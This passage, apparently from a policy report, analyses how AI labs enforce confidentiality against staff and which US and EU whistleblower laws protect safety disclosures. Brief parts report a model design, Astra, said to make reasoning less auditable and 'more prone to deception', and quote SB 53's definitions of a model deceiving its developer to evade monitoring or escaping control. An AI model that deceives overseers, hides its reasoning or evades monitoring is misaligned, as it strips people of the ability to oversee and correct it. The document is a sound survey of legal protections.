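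The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set a firmer limit in 2011 with Rule 21F-17, which forbids impeding anyone from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC first enforced the rule against a contract in 2015, when the engineering company KBR paid $130,000. KBR had warned witnesses in internal investigations that they could be dismissed for discussing the matter without permission. The SEC knew of nobody the warning had silenced, but it treated the wording as a violation.

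The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 because its severance agreements made departing staff give up any whistleblower award. A lab that misled investors about a serious safety failure might be committing a securities violation, and its staff could report that to the SEC whatever their contracts said. The rule does not give them a right to tell a reporter.

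The National Labor Relations Act comes closer to protecting conversations with the press. It gives most private-sector employees the right to act together to improve their working conditions, and that can include talking to journalists. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board ruled that an employer could not even offer severance agreements whose broad confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses required workers to give up these rights. The Board's members and rulings change with the presidency, so this one may not last.

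This labour law has two large gaps for AI researchers. It excludes supervisors, who may have the best view of a lab's safety decisions, and it protects complaints about working conditions better than complaints about products. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who, during a contract dispute, handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of their station's programmes but did not mention the dispute. Researchers who jointly protested that managers punished people for raising concerns would have a reasonable claim to protection, but a researcher who acted alone and told a newspaper that a model was dangerous to the public would have a weak one.

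### Arbitration and equity

Many technology companies require their staff to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. In *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018), the Supreme Court allowed employers to require that workers arbitrate individually rather than as a group. Arbitration weakens one of the main reasons to expect leniency from a lab, because a private hearing attracts less publicity than a trial and is less likely to make internal documents public. An arbitrator's decision also sets no precedent, and courts can overturn it only on narrow grounds.

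Arbitration clauses do not bind government agencies. The Supreme Court held in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002) that an employee's agreement to arbitrate did not stop a federal agency from suing the employer. Congress has also exempted some disputes, including retaliation claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at publicly traded companies. In California, *Armendariz v. Foundation Health* (2000) requires a neutral arbitrator, adequate access to evidence and a written decision when employees bring claims based on statutory rights they cannot be made to waive. These rules make arbitration fairer but do not open it to the public.

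Contracts that put an employee's shares at risk can deter disclosure without any hearing. Their legality depends partly on whether the shares have vested, meaning the employee has met the conditions for owning them. California treats earned pay as the worker's property, and an employer that takes back vested shares may break the state's wage laws. Unvested shares are much less secure. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), California's Supreme Court let a bank keep restricted stock that an employee lost by resigning before it vested.

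Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, gives employers more freedom. In *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* (2024), its Supreme Court enforced an agreement under which former partners lost money if they joined a competitor. The court would have reviewed an outright ban on competing for reasonableness, but it did not review this term that way because the partners remained free to compete and accept the loss. Later that year, in *LKQ v. Rutledge*, it applied the same approach to a company's stock awards for employees. A lab might argue that a former researcher is likewise free to speak and accept the loss. This is an inference, since both cases were about competition, and a judge might well see a stronger public interest in hearing about a danger than in letting someone change jobs. A lab could not use the argument to penalise a report to the SEC, but the argument might succeed against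 someone who spoke to a newspaper. No court ruled on the point for OpenAI's former exit agreements, which put vested equity at risk.

### The missing ruling

The clearest test would be a suit against a former employee who had given a newspaper an alarming test result without the technical details. The judge would have to decide whether the result was a trade secret, and whether public policy can excuse a breach of contract when the recipient is a reporter instead of an official. If the judge excused the breach, the law on company secrets would protect some public warnings in a way that the Espionage Act does not. Otherwise, such a source would face less risk of prison than a government leaker but would be fully exposed to a civil claim.

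Courts may not decide this question soon, because labs can dismiss current staff without suing, and any dispute may end in arbitration or a confidential settlement. A dismissed employee could raise the question by suing for wrongful termination, unless an arbitration clause prevented it. Courts will probably decide the appeals in Ding's case sooner, but that decision will concern how much proof prosecutors need that a thief meant to help a foreign state.

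## How AI labs have enforced confidentiality so far

AI companies have mostly punished disclosures by firing people. The government has been harsh on people who helped a foreign state and has mostly left alone those who spoke to the public, but the known cases at AI labs fit that pattern poorly. Labs have fired staff for sharing information with outside researchers and the press as well as with competitors. The people they have left alone are mostly former employees, or staff who gave an opinion without revealing anything confidential.

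### Aschenbrenner and Izmailov

In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and Pavel Izmailov, another researcher who had worked on safety. The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* first reported the firings, but it was unclear what the two were accused of leaking.

Aschenbrenner gave his version that June on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He said he had written a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures future AI would need, removed a reference to a planned computing cluster, and sent the document to three outside researchers for comment. When he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He thought the company had already made a similar planning horizon public. He also said that sharing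 safety ideas this way was normal at OpenAI.

He had earlier received a formal warning for sending board members a memo that called the company's security inadequate against foreign spies. He said OpenAI told him the memo was why it fired him over the document instead of warning him again. OpenAI denied that the security concerns he had raised led to his departure, and disputed his description of its security. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI #8*, relayed the story with the caveat "at least according to Leopold", which still applies because OpenAI has not published the document or its findings. Izmailov appears never to have given a detailed account.

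If Aschenbrenner's account is right, he shared the material with researchers whose advice he wanted, and it was closer to policy than to engineering. He was still dismissed, as he would have been for selling a training method. The dismissals did not end either man's career. Aschenbrenner now runs an investment fund, and Izmailov went on to work at Anthropic.

### Exit agreements

OpenAI's exit agreements restricted staff before they had disclosed anything. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that the company asked departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement clause, which barred them from criticizing the company even if they revealed nothing confidential. The agreement also prohibited them from mentioning that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose vested equity.

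Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused. He had resigned that April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to handle powerful AI responsibly. His shares were worth about $1.7 million, according to the *New York Times*, and made up most of his family's wealth.

OpenAI backed down within days of the Vox report. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, though Vox then published company documents with similar terms and his signature. OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their equity, and Kokotajlo kept his. It also released most former staff from the non-disparagement clause and dropped the clause from its standard paperwork.

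OpenAI apparently never carried out the threat, so a list of punishments would have no entries for the years when the threat was in force. But the threat may have silenced more people than any dismissal, and the secrecy clause kept outsiders from learning about it until a leak made it public. OpenAI's quick retreat after the leak is also some of the best evidence that publicity restrains a lab.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic had used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, as its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that July after questions on an online forum. He said the company would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns.

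Labs can also limit what staff disclose by controlling what they publish. This requires no contract at departure, and discouraging a paper leaves even less of a record than a signed agreement. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of human-level AI, and that the communications and lobbying teams had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish.

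### The Right to Warn letter and the SEC complaint

Kokotajlo and twelve others published the Right to Warn letter on June 4, 2024. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI staff and two came from Google DeepMind. Besides the anonymous reporting process, they asked companies to give up non-disparagement clauses and allow open criticism. Their last and most far-reaching request was that companies not retaliate against people who make confidential information about risks public after other routes have failed.

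Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes the insiders' complaint that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The insiders also demanded protection for staff who raise concerns with the public or inside the company, according to The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024).

All four people who signed the letter while working at OpenAI did so anonymously. Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind, signed by name and kept his job. The difference suggests that OpenAI's staff expected worse treatment, although four people are too few to prove it, and the letter contained no company secrets.

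In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the SEC. They alleged that staff agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving information to regulators, and to waive the financial awards that federal law offers whistleblowers. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. Five senators led by Brian Schatz then asked OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, about agreements that might have kept employees from reporting risks to regulators, according to Whistleblowers Blog. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked how staff were using the company's new safety hotline and how OpenAI followed up on reports, according to CapEdge.

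OpenAI published its *Raising Concerns Policy* that October. The complainants' anonymity makes it impossible to know whether the company punished any of them.

### Korbak, Wang and Balesni

The best-documented case of a lab enforcing confidentiality against safety staff is OpenAI's dismissal of three people in the autumn of 2026. Tomek Korbak was the company's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni also worked on that investigation, and was trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring. Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

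The inquiry reportedly began after The Information published an article on September 1 about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design was said to improve performance while making its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and tried to trace the source, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises *Wall Street Journal* reporting. On September 9, Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman that he was troubled by reports that changes had left Astra "even less auditable and more prone to deception".

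OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings in September and asked them to unlock their personal phones and then show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company found disappearing messages switched on in their conversations with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI suspected them of giving him details of its model designs.

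Employees who want to keep their jobs may find it hard to refuse such a request, so an employer may be able to read their private messages without a search warrant.

News of the dismissals broke on October 1. Korbak said the head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

OpenAI has not said publicly which documents or facts the three disclosed, or to whom. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that the company first said they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and several violations, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. On October 9, the company cited "a thorough investigation", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends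 firing AI safety researchers* (2026). It described the matter to ABC News as a "breach of trust".

The three published a joint letter the day before that statement. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny being the source for The Information, and say they had no reason to leak the story because it undercut their own work. Their individual accounts differ a good deal:

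| Researcher | Contact or access at issue | The researcher's account |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | METR | OpenAI told him, verbally, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. Talking to METR was his job, and internal policy was still "being developed in real time" |
| Balesni | People outside OpenAI working on an agreement to keep models monitorable | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Board members and senior executives knew about the work |
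| Wang | An executive's email account | She had access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |

In Wang's account, no one outside the company received information. If her account is accurate, her case was about access to information inside the company, and using the same phrase for it and the other two cases hides that difference.

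OpenAI could still have had good grounds. The security argument applies to technical secrets such as the details of a design that makes a model more capable, and telling a friendly outsider could expose them as surely as telling a reporter. Disappearing messages also prevent an employer from checking what someone said. But many people use them routinely, and the fact that messages are gone doesn't prove they contained a secret. The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

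The dispute over the rules is easier to judge than the dispute over the messages, because a written rule could help settle it. OpenAI says its policies were clear. Korbak and colleagues say they followed the norms of the time, and Aschenbrenner had said much the same two years earlier. A written rule on what safety staff may send to outside researchers, dated before September 2026, would support OpenAI. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues ask the company to write down how employees may work with outside safety organisations "so that no one has to guess", which suggests they did not think such a rule already existed.

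Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on October 29 with 11 sets of questions and a deadline of November 13. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else who raised safety concerns or talked to safety groups. They also asked OpenAI to promise not to dismiss people for sharing safety information. According to Constantin, the lawmakers wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly in tests, and that the executives replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. If so, staff had already raised safety concerns internally without success.

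Forlini quotes Wang as saying that any colleague who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". OpenAI's vague explanation could make staff cautious even if the company had a sound reason that it has kept private.

### Staff who went to the press or the public

Meta has been the bluntest about press leaks. In February 2025, after a run of stories about its internal meetings and unannounced plans, it told The Verge that it had dismissed about 20 people for sharing confidential information outside the company and expected to dismiss more. A spokesman said leaking broke the rules "no matter the intent", which would rule out a public-interest defence. Meta also runs a large social media business, and it did not say how many of those dismissed worked on AI or whether any had tried to expose a danger.

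Google's clearest case dates from 2022, when Blake Lemoine, an engineer, became convinced that its LaMDA language model was sentient. He told the *Washington Post*, published a transcript of his conversations with the model, and said he had given documents to a senator's office. Google put him on paid leave and dismissed him that July for persistently violating its employment and data security policies. Almost no experts agreed with him about LaMDA, but he sincerely thought he was making a public-interest disclosure, and Google did not treat that as an excuse.

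Seventeen months earlier, Google had fired Margaret Mitchell, who co-led its ethical AI team. It accused her of moving confidential documents out of the company. She had been searching her messages for evidence that managers had mistreated a colleague, Timnit Gebru. As with Wang, the company's complaint did not depend on whether she had given anything to a reporter.

In February 2025, xAI employee Benjamin De Kraker ranked AI models by coding ability in a social media post and included Grok 3, which xAI had not yet released. According to De Kraker, xAI called the mention confidential and told him to delete the post or be dismissed, although Elon Musk had already talked about the model in public. De Kraker resigned.

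Microsoft was more lenient with Shane Jones, an engineer who found that its image generator could produce violent and sexual pictures. Its lawyers made him take down an open letter about a related flaw, but he was still working there when he later wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and published that letter in March 2024. Jones had first reported the problem internally, and the FTC letter described what the product did without explaining how engineers had built it.

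### A suspected spy and a move to a competitor

Labs seem to punish suspected spying much as they punish other breaches, and the government imposes the rest of the penalty. In October 2026, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national and OpenAI engineer, over a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI dismissed him and said the FBI had "moved quickly to make an arrest", according to Slashdot's *FBI Arrests Saudi OpenAI Employee For Planting Recording Device In Conference Room* (2026). The judge initially kept him in jail as a flight risk. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that prosecutors cited his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family.

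In late November the same judge approved his release on a $1 million bond. His lawyer wrote in a motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working as an unregistered foreign agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). He is charged only with intercepting conversations, and nobody has yet shown that he was acting as a foreign agent.

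OpenAI imposed the same penalty on Alfozan as on Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Alfozan also faced about six weeks in jail and a federal charge, which only the government could impose. No criminal charge or lawsuit against the other three is known.

Dismissal can also be a light punishment for someone a competitor wants to hire. In January 2026 Thinking Machines, an AI start-up, dismissed its co-founder Barret Zoph. Its chief executive, Mira Murati, told staff he was dismissed for "unethical conduct", according to Fortune (2026). People close to the company alleged that he had shared confidential information with competitors, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI announced that it was hiring him, and Fidji Simo, a senior executive there, told staff that OpenAI did not share Murati's concerns. Two colleagues who moved with him were to report to him.

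The allegation against Zoph remains untested, and OpenAI may have had good reason to disbelieve it. But his case shows how much the harm from being fired depends on the next employer. A competitor gains from an engineer's knowledge, though it may worry that a safety researcher known for talking to outsiders would disclose its information too.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months and said on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that he gave up his equity. Those shares had probably not vested, since technology companies usually require a year's work first, so he would have lost them even if he had resigned quietly.

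Several Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon under their own names. Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Samuel Marks added that it could happen within a few years. No sanction against Hubinger, Marks or Coxon is known.

New York City's council invited Coxon to a hearing on October 5. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. The company had agreed to appear after the council warned that it might issue subpoenas, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). CBS News reported that Coxon repeated his warning in his testimony. As far as is publicly known, Anthropic did not try to stop him from speaking.

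This looks like the government's leniency towards most press sources, but Coxon only described what people in the industry believe. Unlike a leaker, he revealed no test result, incident report or design. Anthropic could hardly call the belief a secret, since it warned of "existential risks to humanity" in its own filing for a stock market listing. A fairer comparison with OpenAI's dismissals would be Anthropic's treatment of an employee who sent an unreleased evaluation to an outside researcher, but no such case is public.

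OpenAI has also left some public critics alone. In February 2026, KFGO reports, a researcher who had resigned over OpenAI's plans for advertising in ChatGPT explained her objections in the *New York Times*. No lawsuit is known to have followed. News also emerged that week that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed a plan to allow erotica (Tech Brew, 2026). The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". Her dismissal is not a confidentiality case on its face, but it shows how hard it is to classify dismissals by the employer's stated reason.

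### What the labs promise

Published commitments differ mainly in whether a company wrote them with AI risks in mind.

| Company | Document | Main commitment to staff |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) | A hotline that accepts anonymous reports, no retaliation, and freedom to report to government agencies |
| Anthropic | *Responsible Scaling Policy*, October 2024 version | An anonymous way to report breaches of the policy, and no non-disparagement terms that stop people raising safety concerns publicly |
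| Google DeepMind | Google's *Code of Conduct* | No retaliation for reporting a possible breach of the code, company policy or the law |
| Meta | *Code of Conduct* | No retaliation for reporting suspected violations in good faith |
| xAI | *Risk Management Framework*, August 2025 version | Protection for taking imminent threats to public safety to government agencies |

Google's and Meta's codes cover misconduct in general, so an employee worried about a dangerous model may first have to identify a rule that somebody broke. xAI's commitment covers danger itself, but the word "imminent" could exclude the early warnings that are most useful. Of these commitments, only Anthropic's deals with public statements. It protects criticism, but would not clearly protect an employee who gave a newspaper a confidential test result to support it.

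None of the commitments in the table gives staff a right to talk to an outside evaluator, though such contacts were the central issue in Korbak's and Balesni's cases. OpenAI has gone further in another way. On September 12, 2026, Altman promised to give independent evaluators lasting access like an employee's. That would let evaluators ask for information, but employees who answered would carry the risk unless the company also says what they may share.

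### Recipient and sanction

The table sorts the main cases by who received the information, or who the employer suspected had received it. "None known" means no sanction has become public.

| Recipient | Person and company | Employer's response | Penalty from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign state, suspected or intended | Alfozan, OpenAI | Dismissal | Jail before trial; a charge of interception |
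| | Ding, Google | He had already resigned | A year less a day for trade secret theft |
| Competitor | Li, xAI | Lawsuit after he resigned | None known |
| | Zoph, Thinking Machines | Dismissal, on disputed grounds | None known |
| Outside researcher or evaluator | Aschenbrenner, OpenAI | Dismissal | None known |
| | Korbak and Balesni, OpenAI | Dismissal | None known |
| Press or public, while employed | Lemoine, Google | Dismissal | None known |
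| | About 20 people, Meta | Dismissal | None known |
| | De Kraker, xAI | Threat of dismissal, then resignation | None known |
| | Jones, Microsoft | Order to delete a post | None known |
| | Hubinger and Marks, Anthropic | None known | None known |
| Press or public, after leaving | Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Threat to equity, withdrawn | None known |
| | Coxon, Anthropic | None known | None known |
| Government | SEC complainants, OpenAI | None known | None known |
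| No outside recipient established | Izmailov and Wang, OpenAI; Mitchell, Google | Dismissal | None known |

In the right-hand column, the criminal penalties went to people suspected of helping a foreign state, much as in the government's record, but the employers' own responses don't follow that pattern. Companies dismissed people in almost every group of current employees, and those who kept their jobs had revealed little or nothing confidential. Whether someone still worked there and whether they passed on internal information predict the company's response better than who received the information.

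That conclusion rests on an incomplete sample. A dismissal for leaking makes news when the person is well known or chooses to speak, so the table leaves out people who left quietly. Meta's announcement alone covered about twice as many people as all the named dismissals in the table, and Meta identified none of them. Tolerated leaks are even harder to see. News outlets often publish inside information about AI companies, as The Information did with its story about Astra, but the table doesn't include sources whom the employer never finds or decides to ignore.

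These gaps could distort the picture in either direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff make 100 unauthorised disclosures and a lab dismisses 10 people for them, so the true punishment rate is 10%. If every dismissal becomes public but only one in twenty of the tolerated disclosures does, outsiders see 10 dismissals and four or five tolerated disclosures, and conclude that the lab punishes about 69% of disclosures. If only one in ten dismissals becomes public, they see one dismissal and the same four or five tolerated disclosures, and the apparent rate falls to about 18%.

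Stated motives are also hard to verify. Companies have legal reasons to say little about why they dismissed someone, and the dismissed person has reasons to describe the disclosure as a warning. In most of these cases, outsiders have only a detailed account from the former employee and a general denial from the company.

Figures like those the FBI gave Congress for 2005 to 2009 would help most. Each lab could report how many suspected disclosures it investigated in a year, whether it found the source, who received the information and what happened to the employee. The counts would need to separate technical secrets from safety findings. Otherwise, if labs treated public warnings more gently than leaks to competitors, readers couldn't tell whether the、recipient or the content explained the difference. The counts should also include executives who brief reporters. An independent auditor would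 have to check the records, since a lab could make itself look lenient by recording a different reason for a dismissal. Casar and his colleagues sought a small part of this information when they asked OpenAI about other people it had dismissed for raising concerns or talking to safety groups.

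## Which safety disclosures whistleblower law protects

American employers can usually dismiss someone for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Whistleblower laws are the main limit on a lab punishing staff for safety disclosures, but each law protects only certain people who report certain things to certain recipients. *Whistleblower Protections* (2026), an overview of US law, describes disclosure through a recognised mechanism, such as a regulator's complaint process, and a phone call to a newspaper does not qualify as one.

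### Dangers that break no law

Like the trade secret immunity, most US whistleblower laws protect only reports of illegal conduct. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, use the Hugging Face break-in as an example. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen the danger and warned a government body, they think it unclear whether the law would have protected that employee, who might not have been able to point to a broken rule.

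The law also tends to lag behind new technology. Bullock and Arnold recall that when the file-sharing service Napster started in 1999, it was unclear whether its practices were legal. By the time courts had ruled, other sites were using slightly different technology, and the Supreme Court did not rule on those until 2005. An employee who could safely report only illegal conduct would have had to guess whether a report was protected.

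Some workers already have wider protection. Federal employees can report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even if no one has broken a law, and railway workers can report hazardous conditions. The earlier example of the researcher whose test showed a model helping novices to attack a power grid's software can illustrate what lab staff can do. In this version, managers have seen the result and are going ahead with the launch anyway.

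### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has protected some lab staff since January 1, 2026. The full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an archive of AI laws. The act applies to "frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework.

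Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explain that SB 53 leaves companies to design their own risk practices and lets public bodies check what they claim. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way of checking, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. If that is right, the law works only if lab staff feel safe enough to send tips.

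SB 53's own whistleblower section protects only a "covered employee", defined as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include injuries caused by a loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities should qualify, but an engineer who trains the model and happens to see the same result may not. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

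Luskin (2025) points out in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that the definition leaves out contractors, consultants and external auditors. Luskin also argues that a concern should not have to result in deaths or injuries to count. The wording is less strict than this suggests, because coverage depends on whether the employee's job covers the risk of an incident, not on whether an incident has happened.

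A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things. One is that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

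- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

Read literally, this excludes the power grid result, because the model helped human attackers instead of acting alone and the weapon was software. Even if such an attack could black out hospitals and kill hundreds of people, the researcher's report would not concern a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. A court might take a broader view if the model had done most of the work itself.

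An employee can also report a violation of SB 53, which could help the researcher. A large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the lab promised in its framework to hold back a model that gave this kind of help, launching it would probably be a violation. The protection therefore depends partly on what the lab has promised, and staff at a lab with a vague framework have less to report.

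The employee can go to the attorney general, "a federal authority", a superior, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Luskin finds it unclear whether "attorney general" refers to California's or the federal one. It must include California's, since the act also requires the attorney general to send the state legislature a yearly summary of staff reports. Luskin also finds it unclear whether a member of Congress is a federal authority, which is a more serious doubt. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused in the report.

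An employee who alleges retaliation has to show that the report was a contributing factor in it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for independent reasons. The employee can ask for an injunction, which the court should grant if it has reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The court must also consider whether other staff would be afraid to speak. An appeal doesn't suspend the injunction. Employees who win can recover their legal fees, but Luskin notes that the section does not spell out back pay or damages.

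No whistleblower claim under SB 53 is publicly known. That is weak evidence of how many people have used the law, because staff reports are exempt from California's public records law and nobody has a reason to sue over a report that leads to no retaliation. From January 1, 2027, the attorney general must produce annual summaries with anonymised totals.

### The general laws of California and New York

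California's older whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in any job who report a suspected violation of law to the government or inside the company. LawAI calls it the most important existing protection for staff at frontier AI companies. Its main gap is that it does not protect reports of dangers that break no law.

SB 53 has narrowed that gap. According to FindLaw's copy of the new whistleblower section, employees who are not "covered" keep the right to report violations of SB 53 under section 1102.5. So an engineer outside the risk team could report that the lab had broken its framework, but not that a lawful model was dangerous.

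The remedies under section 1102.5 are also clearer. Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) lists damages, a civil penalty and, since 2020, legal fees. Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024) gives the penalty as up to $10,000 per violation, paid to the employee. It also shows that a new employer may not punish someone for a report made in an earlier job. California law presumes retaliation if a company dismisses someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the company proves otherwise.

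However, section 1102.5 does not protect employees from action by their employer for breaching the confidentiality of trade secrets. A lab could argue that the researcher lost protection by handing over the test report itself. The federal immunity for confidentially reporting suspected crimes to officials should protect the researcher against a trade secret claim, but it is less certain to override this exception. Describing the test result without copying the report would be safer.

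New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with California's and Illinois's laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Staff will then be able to report violations of the RAISE Act too, but their broader protection comes from section 740 of New York's Labor Law. That section covers disclosures about substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety as well as illegal conduct, and it protects former employees and independent contractors.

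If the power grid researcher worked in New York, the law would protect them for reporting the danger even if the lab had broken no promise and the danger would not kill more than 50 people. They could tell a supervisor or a public body, including Congress. Before going to a public body, they would normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer, except in cases such as an imminent and serious danger. On paper, a lab's New York staff are better protected when they warn of dangers that break no law than its staff in San Francisco, where more of the work happens.

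### Sarbanes-Oxley and a stock market listing

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. It protects staff of publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud, including fraud against shareholders. According to Luskin, the outside parties they can report to are members and committees of Congress and federal regulatory or law enforcement agencies. They can also tell a supervisor. Staff who win a retaliation case can get their jobs back, with back pay, interest and damages. In *Murray v. UBS* (2024), the Supreme Court held that whistleblowers do not have to prove that their employer meant to retaliate.

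Staff at Google, Meta and Microsoft already have this protection because their companies are listed. Anthropic had not yet gone public when *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) reported a senator's complaint about its chief executive's warnings. Going public would bring Anthropic's staff under the act. It would also give them more statements to challenge, because listed companies must describe their business and risks to investors in a prospectus and regular reports.

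If a listed lab had told investors that it never released models that failed dangerous-capability tests, the power grid researcher could reasonably suspect securities fraud. But if the prospectus had said that managers might release such a model anyway, the launch could be just as dangerous without involving fraud. Because Sarbanes-Oxley is designed to protect investors from deception, it protects the public from dangerous products only when the company has also misled investors about them.

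Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues note in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026) that more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act were dismissed, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court applied it to contractors' employees in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014). SB 53's definition of "covered employee" could similarly leave some workers unprotected.

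### Europe's rule on going public

The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of certain EU laws. Since August 2, 2026, those laws have included the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. If the lab offered its model in the EU, ignoring the power grid result could breach the Act.

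The directive covers former staff, shareholders, volunteers and people working for contractors as well as employees. They can report inside the company or go straight to a public authority. Unlike the American laws above, it also protects them if they go public, provided that they meet one of these conditions:

- they reported to an authority, which took no appropriate action in time, usually three months
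- they reasonably believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest
- they reasonably believe that an authority would be unlikely to deal with the breach, or that reporting to it would risk retaliation

A source who meets the directive's conditions is not liable for revealing trade secrets if they had reasonable grounds to think this was necessary to expose the breach. An ambiguous test result may make the condition on imminent danger hard to meet. The source must also suspect a breach of EU law, not just a danger. The directive excludes classified information.

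The protection mostly helps people who work in the EU. If a lab dismissed someone in San Francisco, an American court would apply American law. Google DeepMind's headquarters are in London, where a 1998 British law protects disclosures about dangers to health and safety, whether or not the dangers are illegal. This includes disclosures to the press in some circumstances, if they are reasonable and not made for personal gain.

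### The federal bill

In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, S. 1792, which would give AI staff nationwide their own whistleblower protection. Three Republicans and three Democrats eventually sponsored it. The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whether or not they work on risk, and the danger they report would not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths.

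It protects reports of two kinds of problem. An "AI violation" is either an AI-related breach of federal law or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. The person reporting needs only to reasonably believe that one of these exists.

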